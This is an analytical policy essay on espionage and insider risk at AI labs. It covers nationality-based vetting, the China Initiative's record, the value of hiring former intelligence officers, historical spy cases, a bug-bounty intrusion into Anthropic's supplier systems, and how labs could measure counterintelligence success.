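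Other parts of the government have taken a milder line. The presidential memo directing security agencies to protect frontier models listed "personnel vetting" among the kinds of help they could offer companies. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office released a letter with questions about how the administration had handled the Anthropic order and how officials would avoid cutting off foreign employees "who pose no real risk", in the words of Fortune (2026). After the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, Attorney General Todd Blanche described the case as an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal from OpenAI (Tucker, 2026).

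### The China Initiative

The Justice Department has already tried a programme built around one country, the China Initiative, which it launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft carried out for China. It also told prosecutors to look for "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers who might pass technology to China.

In December 2021, MIT Technology Review listed 77 China Initiative cases. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both spying and ordinary trade-secret theft. Of the 148 defendants, 130 were of Chinese heritage and 40 had pleaded guilty or been convicted. The low number of convictions makes the prosecutors' record look worse than it was, because some cases were unfinished and many defendants, including accused hackers, were in China, where US authorities could not arrest them.

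One of the successes is very relevant to AI labs. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, approached a GE Aviation engineer through an invitation to give a talk at a Chinese university, with travel paid. The company and the FBI together lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and he received a 20-year sentence.

The university cases went much worse for prosecutors. In many of them, professors were accused of leaving Chinese posts or funding off grant forms, not of theft. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a mistrial. But some of the suspicions about undisclosed ties were correct. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, was convicted of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme.

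The department ended the Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no racial bias in its decisions, but that the Initiative had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Some lawyers and activists believe the Initiative has effectively returned, and say the Trump administration has stepped up its targeting of Chinese scientists (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*).

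The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues studied the effects of the Justice Department's China Initiative in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities answered a survey. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89% wanted to help keep the United States a leader in science.

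Participation was voluntary and an advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, helped run the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to take part. Those who said they had thought about leaving also may not actually leave.

Xie and colleagues therefore tracked actual moves, using the addresses on scientists' published papers. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States left in 2010, and 2,621 left in 2021. The share who went to China, including Hong Kong, rose from 48% to 67%. Departures were rising before 2018 and rose faster afterwards. The Initiative probably contributed, but China was also offering better-funded jobs, and the pandemic disrupted travel and family life in the same years.

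### From universities to AI labs

Only part of this evidence applies to the labs. Professors depended on federal grants, and the legal danger came from the disclosure forms for those grants, which a researcher at OpenAI doesn't fill in. The labs also pay far more than universities, and a researcher who feels unwelcome at one lab can move to another without leaving California. But lab researchers know trade secrets, which most professors don't, so suspicion of them is less far-fetched and an accusation could do them more harm.

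The survey's percentages would be a poor guide to how people at Anthropic or Meta feel. The general pattern, that a few mistaken accusations can frighten many people who did nothing wrong, is more likely to carry over. Scientists' moves are harder to compare. In Carnegie's count, which covers the years of the Initiative, 87 of 100 leading AI researchers stayed, so fear may seldom be strong enough to drive the most sought-after people abroad. But the people most likely to leave may have been younger and never on the list.

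Researchers who have left the labs have said a little about why. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who spent less than a year at Anthropic, moved to Google DeepMind in 2025. He wrote that about 40% of his reason was disagreement with the company's "anti-China" statements, after Anthropic had described China as an adversarial nation. Vetting had nothing to do with it, and he stayed in the industry and the country. (Another Yao Shunyu, whose name differs by one Chinese character, left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent that year.)

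Immigration rules can remove researchers whom a lab wants to keep. In April 2025 the US government refused permanent residence to Kai Chen, a Canadian at OpenAI who had lived in the United States for 12 years and worked on its GPT-4.5 model. OpenAI said there may have been a problem with the paperwork. There are few accounts of the vetting itself, perhaps because researchers who say they were questioned about foreign ties could make future employers wary of them.

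### Should nationality count?

The best argument for keeping citizens of some countries out of sensitive work is that their governments can coerce even loyal employees. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can threaten relatives who live there. Someone in Wen's position might have no wish to help Beijing and still hand over a file to keep her father out of prison. Her employer can't protect him or search Chinese police or party records to find out whether anyone has approached the family.

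Some senators want the government to act on this argument at its own national laboratories, which do nuclear weapons work as well as open science. A letter described by The Washington Times (2026) argued in January that up to 3,200 Chinese nationals had received access in recent years, that such numbers can overwhelm the screeners, and that screening can't reveal who has links to the Communist Party. IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026) reports that Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee made the same case in June and promoted the GATE Act, a bill to restrict access for people from adversary countries. If vetting can't reveal such links, it may be more honest to apply a simple rule than to conduct a long investigation that finds nothing.

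Conviction records give this position some support. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, which favours open immigration, counted 1,485 people who committed espionage or related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60% were born abroad, far above the foreign-born share of the population. His count includes illegal exports as well as spying, and it reflects whom investigators chose to watch. Even if foreign-born people commit these crimes at a higher rate, nearly everyone a nationality rule excluded would be innocent, because very few people of any nationality commit them.

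A rule against Chinese citizens would exclude Wen even if no official had ever contacted her parents. Congress would probably have to authorise it, since current law protects her as a permanent resident. Mark would pass, although Aldrich Ames was a US citizen in debt when he first sold CIA secrets to Moscow in 1985. Anke would pass too, and so would a Saudi engineer, because Saudi Arabia is a US partner and wouldn't normally be on a list of adversaries.

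Citizenship is also only a rough guide to who could be pressured through family. Consider a hypothetical lab where 150 people have close relatives in China: 50 Chinese citizens on visas, 40 Chinese citizens with permanent residence and 60 US citizens. A rule that copied export law would cover the 50 on visas and miss the other 100, whom Chinese officials could also pressure. A rule for all Chinese citizens would still miss the 60 US citizens, and it would cover any Chinese citizens at the lab whose close relatives had all left China.

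Excluding foreign researchers can send their knowledge to the country it was meant to be kept from. The Federation of American Scientists argues that researchers who lose federal funding on security grounds still have their ideas and now have a reason to look for money elsewhere. Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties and left in 1955 for China, where he led the missile programme. One case doesn't establish how often this happens, but Chinese researchers dismissed from an AI lab would still know its training methods.

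Just Security proposes judging people instead by their conduct and by how exposed they are to pressure. The model is an arms-export rule under which nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access. Under that rule, the employer looks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with government agents. Under the proposal, most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official sanctions lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would have their contacts reviewed, and the few who could copy weights or disable safeguards would go through something closer to a clearance investigation. Simon (2026), in a paper for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, similarly argues for openness by default, with safeguards in clearly defined sensitive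 areas.

Under this approach, a reviewer would ask Wen how often she speaks to her parents, what they do for a living and whether anyone has taken an interest in her job. Depending on her answers, the reviewer might let her train models but not copy weights. The reviewer would also ask Mark about his debt, and would treat it as less serious if he were paying it off. Anke would pass quickly unless the reviewer learned that she was advising a start-up in Shenzhen, which a nationality rule would have missed.

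Parents abroad count as exposure, so the reviewer may exclude much the same people as a nationality rule would, after a more intrusive process. Someone at the lab also has to be willing to raise the subject. Leopold Aschenbrenner says HR called his worries about Chinese espionage racist, which suggests that doing so can go badly, whichever side was at fault.

California law also makes vetting harder by letting applicants ask for a copy of an outside firm's background report on them, in addition to the notice that federal rules require. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Just Security suggests that the government do the sensitive part of the check and give the lab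 only a recommendation, or that Congress override California's procedures for a few roles. Either change would make checks more thorough, but an applicant whom investigators had confused with someone of the same name might never learn why the lab turned them down.

The third position is to limit access for everyone. If no employee can copy the weights alone, the lab doesn't need to judge whether Wen, Mark or Anke is most likely to try. This also helps Wen, because there is less point in threatening the parents of someone who can't deliver the weights. No one has grounds to claim discrimination, and the limits also work against a US-born spy with no foreign ties. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel, an ally, was born in Texas.

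Equal limits can't remove all the risk. All three researchers would still know the training methods they use every day, and restricting those more tightly would slow down everyone's work. The lab must also choose who holds the approvals for copying weights, which means judging individuals, though perhaps 20 of them instead of 2,000. A lab would therefore do best to start with equal limits and look closely at the conduct and exposure of the few people who need more access, using nationality only where export law or a government contract requires it.

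How the lab treats someone who reports pressure may matter more than any of these rules. If an official visited Wen's parents, she would probably be the first person in the United States to know. But under a strict nationality rule, telling the security team about the visit would confirm the suspicion that keeps people like her out. The lab could promise in writing that anyone who reports an approach will keep their job and pay, even if they must move to less sensitive work while the FBI investigates.

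## Do former intelligence officers make labs harder to spy on?

Former officers can protect a lab only if they know something useful that its other staff don't and the lab gives them enough authority to act on it. They do have useful knowledge, though mostly about spying that works through people and much less about hacking. There is more reason to doubt that they have the authority.

### What former officers know

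The most unusual thing former intelligence officers know is how a foreign service recruits someone. An officer who has recruited agents knows the usual order: find out who has access, learn what that person wants or fears, arrange a meeting that looks accidental, and ask for something harmless before asking for a secret. The target rarely feels that anything is wrong while the requests are still harmless.

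In 2026, a woman at a New York gym started talking to an engineer from Google's AI division, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. She said she came from a small town near where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He felt uneasy and told Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. He became suspicious without expert help, but he needed to tell someone who knew that spies commonly invent a shared background.

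In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave staff advice about spies, including to avoid strangers at industry events and not to drink alone in hotel bars. According to IANS, some companies also discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. A good former officer could improve on these measures. Researchers go to conferences partly to meet strangers, so advice on which questions to report afterwards would be more useful. Excluding single men from trips would probably break California's law against discrimination by sex and marital status. It also might not reduce the risk, because married men may be easier to blackmail.

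Former investigators also know how to run an inquiry without spoiling it. In the invented case of Marta Kell, a former FBI agent would probably have called the bureau before the interview, so agents could decide whether to watch the consultant first.

### What they may lack

Many former officers learned their work on closed networks, where staff use government computers and documents carry classification labels. A lab rents computers in several data centres and connects its systems to many outside suppliers. Thousands of its programs hold their own access keys, and AI agents open files for employees. An investigator who looks only for the person who opened a file could miss that a program opened it with a key someone had left in shared code.

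Former intelligence officers may also misjudge what is normal at an AI lab. At an intelligence agency, an employee who worked at 3 a.m., exchanged encrypted messages with foreign scientists, talked to a competitor about a job and suddenly became rich would deserve a close look. At an AI lab, many employees could fit this description. Until former officers learn the difference, they will raise many false alarms, and researchers who have been wrongly suspected will be less willing to report a strange encounter.

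Some methods that are legal for an FBI agent are illegal for a company. An agent can secretly record a conversation with a suspect, but a private investigator who secretly recorded a confidential interview in California would generally be committing a crime, because state law requires everyone in the conversation to agree. Someone used to government rules could also mistakenly break the limits on polygraphs and credit reports.

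A lab can fill these gaps fairly easily, because its own cloud engineers, researchers and lawyers can work on cases alongside the former officer. It would be much harder to find someone who knows how a foreign intelligence service recruits but has never worked in government.

### What the CIA, FBI and NSA missed

US agencies have far more of this expertise than any lab and far greater powers to investigate their own staff, yet they failed for years to catch some of the most damaging insiders in their history.

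Aldrich Ames was running a counterintelligence branch in the CIA's Soviet division when he began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. The Soviet authorities executed about ten of the people he betrayed. The CIA knew within about a year that it was losing sources alarmingly fast, but it assigned few people to investigate and spent a long time on explanations other than a mole, such as compromised communications. In 1989 Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary below $70,000. A colleague reported his spending that year, but Ames had a cover story about his wife's wealthy family, and the FBI didn't arrest him until more than four years later.

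The colleague had recognised one of the best-known warning signs of espionage, so ignorance wasn't the main problem. The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed poor management, weak cooperation with the FBI and a reluctance to believe that one of the agency's own officers could be a spy. A former CIA officer at a lab may well be less trusting because of this case. But researchers and managers also like and trust each other, and someone has to follow up a report about a popular colleague even when other work is more urgent.

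Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who specialised in Soviet counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He knew how the bureau looked for spies, and he searched its case database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported in 1990 that Hanssen had unexplained cash, but the bureau did not follow it up. In the late 1990s investigators wrongly concluded that a CIA officer was the spy, and the CIA kept him off work for well over a year. Investigators identified Hanssen only after the FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly $7 million, for material from Moscow's file.

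The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2003 that Hanssen had escaped detection because of weaknesses in the FBI's internal security rather than great skill. The FBI identified him by buying a file from Russian intelligence, which no lab could do, so a lab would need other ways to catch someone like him. It could at least record every search its investigators make and have someone outside their team review the records.

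Foreign intelligence services also try to recruit current and former officials. In June 2026 US authorities seized websites that posed as consulting companies and offered paid research work to people with national security expertise (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds*). Prosecutors said the supposed consultants had persuaded some US officials to sell sensitive information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*). A lab that hires former officers may therefore hire some whom a foreign service has already approached.

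Edward Snowden, by contrast, is not publicly known to have been recruited by a foreign service before he copied the NSA's files and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. His administrator access let him reach far more than he needed, and he reportedly used ordinary software to collect documents automatically. His office in Hawaii reportedly lacked the agency's latest monitoring tools. An expert on Russian or Chinese recruitment could have done little to stop him. The NSA then tightened its rules, but another contractor, Harold Martin, had been taking classified material home for about two decades when the FBI arrested him in 2016.

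These cases make the agencies look worse than they are, because the public hears about few of the spies they catch early and none of the people they deter. But in the Ames and Hanssen cases, someone noticed a relevant warning sign and reported it to the right organisation, which did too little. A lab could hire excellent former officers and still do too little about the warnings it receives.

### Who can overrule security staff?

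According to Huxiu, a recruiter of security staff told the press that security teams have no veto and executives do as they please. In the same article, a former head of security at the chip-equipment maker ASML says that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk that a foreign intelligence service will target their executives, because the subject reminds people of James Bond. The 90% is his impression, not a survey result. *The Executive Blind Spot in Corporate Counterintelligence* (Bosch, 2026) describes the same weakness, drawing on Greg Rinckey, a former US Army intelligence officer.

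Executives are attractive targets. Even a chief executive who cannot copy the model weights knows the company's plans, can introduce a stranger to almost anyone and can order staff to make an exception. Eric O'Neill, the former FBI operative whom Ma quotes, warns that by the time security staff raise a concern, an executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen." He recommends giving other people a way to intervene. An employee whose salary and promotion depend on the chief executive would struggle to do so alone.

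The November 2026 affair at the chipmaker Nvidia is the best-known recent example of this difficulty, though nobody has established that espionage took place. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after acknowledging a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. US officials believe Chinese intelligence recruited her. China denies it, and Huang told House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. It reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had found no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Rise More Than 5.5%* (2026).

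The congressional inquiries continue, and they concern more than the relationship. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the main questions were whether Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had put profits ahead of national security and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

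Nvidia needed a way to find out whether the woman had links to an intelligence service, even if she had none. The company spent nearly $4 million protecting Huang in its 2026 financial year, Tuddenham reports, and was also hiring counterintelligence staff. Hendrix describes the relationship as undisclosed. Security staff can't assess a contact they don't know about, and if they do learn of one, they need to be able to report it to someone other than the chief executive.

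A lab could require executives to report close foreign contacts under the same rules as everyone else, and let the head of security take concerns directly to a board committee. It could also require executives to record in writing any decision to override security advice, so that the directors would know about it. OpenAI may be better placed than most companies to oversee security at board level, because a former NSA director, Paul Nakasone, is on its board. The public doesn't know whether its security staff can go to him without management's permission. OpenAI employees had warned its leaders for years about weak security, so the company's problem may have been less a lack of expertise than leaders' unwillingness to act on it.

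### What Cathedral reached at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, an AI and cybersecurity start-up, got into some of Anthropic's internal systems while taking part in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, founded Cathedral. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that Cathedral's AI agents got in through flaws in business software from outside suppliers and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

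Cathedral said its agents found the route in under 12 hours. Logan Graham of Anthropic replied that the attack had taken "several days" (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*). The two figures may describe different parts of the same attempt, since Anthropic says the researchers spent days failing to break its own software before turning to the suppliers.

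Anthropic says Cathedral entered only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access that day and told federal officials, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules, hiding some of what it did and exaggerating the importance of its findings. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data.

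Each company has an interest in its own version of events. Cathedral sells security to companies and the government. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly took part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the newspaper's invitation. He said the problem of outside suppliers was common and difficult but that Anthropic could have managed it better, 凤凰网 reports. An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had also criticised the company's reliance on ordinary commercial software.

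Anthropic had hired dozens of people for counterintelligence by then, but few of them would have been responsible for the settings of a sales database, so the test is weak evidence about how good they are. It is stronger evidence that hiring former officers isn't enough to make a lab hard to spy on, because a foreign service that finds the researchers too careful can attack a supplier instead.

But a former case officer would have seen the value of what Cathedral reached. A foreign intelligence service could use records of salaries and job offers to find a researcher who is paid less than colleagues or is thinking of leaving, and meeting transcripts to learn who has quarrelled with whom. The lab might rank a personnel system far below its model weights, even though a foreign service looking for recruits would want it first. Someone with experience recruiting sources could persuade the lab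 to protect it better.

OpenAI responded by hiring Cathedral. Wright reports that in November OpenAI announced that Cathedral's team would use OpenAI's models to test the lab's defences, and that the lab was more than quadrupling its rewards for finding critical flaws. An outside attacker can find holes that nobody inside was looking for, and Cathedral's founders did so without having had careers in counterintelligence.

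### The recorder as a test of OpenAI's defences

OpenAI found the recorder in its executive conference room about two days after it thinks someone put it there. Tuddenham reports that the company's countermeasures team, which checks rooms for listening devices, found it. Many companies have no such team. The hidden camera that followed is a standard investigative method. OpenAI did well at the narrow task of finding a bug and gathering evidence without scaring off a suspect.

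Finding the device within two days could also have been partly luck. If a team checked a room once a week and someone hid a device there on a random day, the team would find it within two days about 29% of the time. One discovery can't show how often OpenAI checks or how many devices it misses.

OpenAI had employed the accused engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, for over a year by then. If prosecutors are right that he was recording throughout September, vetting and monitoring failed to stop him for several weeks. He has pleaded not guilty. Nobody has shown that he meant to harm the company when it hired him, and a background check at that point could not have found any plan he formed later.

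The corporate security department under Aristedes Mahairas, the former FBI executive, may deserve credit for the quick discovery, but OpenAI hasn't said who ordered the check or why. A company could buy the same kind of check from a specialist firm.

### Help from the FBI and the military

A former official can shorten the time between a suspicion and an investigation. OpenAI's executives didn't tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in. In 2026 they reported the recorder promptly, and agents arrested a suspect nine days after its discovery. The new staff may have encouraged the quick report, but hiding a recorder is also an obvious crime that leaves physical evidence, which makes it easier to report.

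Labs also want warnings from the government. They don't need former officials to get the public ones, such as the warning about distillation that the NSA, FBI and CISA issued in September 2026 (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). A private warning that names an employee or supplier would be much more useful, but the information may be classified. The government could brief a lab employee who has a security clearance, but that person might then be unable to tell colleagues why they should look at a certain account.

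Help from military investigators can be one-sided, as some executives complain in DiMolfetta's report on the Nvidia allegations. When a company hands over logs and names, an investigator who explains what the records show may expose a source or warn a suspect. Officials also can't easily give one lab an advantage over its competitors, and former officers can't remove either reason for secrecy.

Companies also withhold information, perhaps because they fear bad publicity or worry that asking for help will lead to an inquiry into their own conduct. Hiring someone the FBI trusts may reassure both sides, but only if the lab's lawyers and executives let that person contact the FBI.

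Personal contacts also lose value as agencies change. The Justice and Commerce departments set up a joint strike force against technology theft in 2023, and it had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, IANS reports, then announced a new task force on the misuse of advanced AI in November 2026. A former prosecutor who knew the strike force's staff might not know anyone in the office now responsible. Federal ethics law also bars many senior officials from trying to influence their old agency on an employer's behalf for at least a year after they leave.

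The government may not have much expertise to spare. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). If they are right, each experienced officer who moves from the FBI or CIA to a lab makes that company safer but leaves the agency with one fewer person to investigate threats to all the labs.

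### Divided loyalty

Employees may wonder whether a former CIA or FBI officer will pass information about them to the government. A researcher from China or Iran has particular reason to worry, because an insider-risk file might mention relatives, money and immigration problems. Foreign customers may also fear that the US government will see what they type into a model. After Snowden's disclosures, the German government decided in 2014 to end a contract with Verizon, an American telecoms company, partly over concerns about US surveillance.

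The labs' business with the government makes the suspicion easier to believe. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush to hire former intelligence staff to contracts from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which it describes as lifelines for AI companies whose market values are at risk. A former officer who investigates colleagues doesn't necessarily help win those contracts, but an employee can't easily tell the two jobs apart.

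Former officers no longer take orders from their agencies, but some still have a reason to avoid annoying the US government, even if they would never spy on a colleague. Some hope to return to government, and others want to keep a security clearance that officials can revoke.

Hiring former officers changes customers' legal position very little. US law already lets the government compel American companies to hand over some customers' data, whoever runs the security department. A German bank that objects to this would have the same objection to an American lab with no former officers.

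Anthropic is also some evidence that such ties don't make a company obedient. Despite having former CIA and NSA officials on its advisory council, it refused in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and accepted a serious conflict with the government. But the council only gives advice, and a company that publicly defies the Pentagon can still have investigators who cooperate closely with the FBI.

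Employees have the stronger complaint, because a company can often share its own personnel records without a court order. A lab could require its lawyers to approve and record every non-emergency disclosure to the government and report the totals to directors. It could also deny insider-risk staff access to customers' conversations. Records that someone outside the security team can check would be more convincing than promises of loyalty.

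The Nvidia affair also raised doubts about the government's advice. A company usually can't find out whether someone works for a foreign intelligence service, so it has to rely on officials. During Huang's absence, Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials give Nvidia's board assurances about his return (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do" (PBS News, *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress*, 2026). The assurances may have been sound, but a board would find it hard to tell an intelligence judgement from a political preference. A former officer could at least ask which agency had made the judgement and on what evidence.

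### How a lab could measure success

Counting the spies a lab catches doesn't measure its security, because the count could rise if security improved or if more spies arrived. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected attempts to recruit staff through seduction had nearly doubled in a year, IANS reports. Foreign services may have become more active or employees better at noticing attempts.

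The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has a similar problem with its figures for defence contractors and universities that do classified work. In its 2026 report it identified about 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get sensitive information or technology, up from about 2,700 in the previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to 22,000. If the attempts came from those reports, the share of reports identified as attempts rose from about 8% to 13%. Staff may have reported fewer harmless contacts, or fewer contacts of every kind.

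A lab would learn more from tests in which it already knows the answer. It could hide a harmless device in a meeting room and see how long someone takes to find it, or hire people to pose as consultants and approach employees. Suppose a former officer trains 200 randomly chosen employees, another 200 take an ordinary online course, and the fake consultants approach all 400 three months later. If 110 of the first group report the approach and only 80 of the second do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the former officer's training probably caused it. The lab would have to warn staff in general terms that it runs such tests, as many companies do with fake phishing emails, or it could lose their trust.

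| Measure | What improvement would look like | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of test approaches | More employees report them | Staff may learn to spot the tests but not real spies |
| Time to find a hidden test device | Shorter | Testers may choose easy hiding places |
| Time from an employee's report to a decision | Shorter | Investigators may rush |
| Security advice that executives override | Fewer cases, with reasons in writing | Staff may stop giving unwelcome advice |
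| Innocent employees under investigation | Fewer for each confirmed case | Investigators may ignore difficult cases |
| Useful private warnings from the government | More, and earlier | The threat may have grown |

The labs would need figures from before the former officers arrived, and several may no longer be able to collect them. They could still compare teams that have had the new training with those that haven't, and share the results with each other through an outside body. No lab has published any of these measures. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a foreign service would benefit from knowing how long a hidden microphone goes undetected, but a lab could publish whether its detection times are improving without giving the times themselves.
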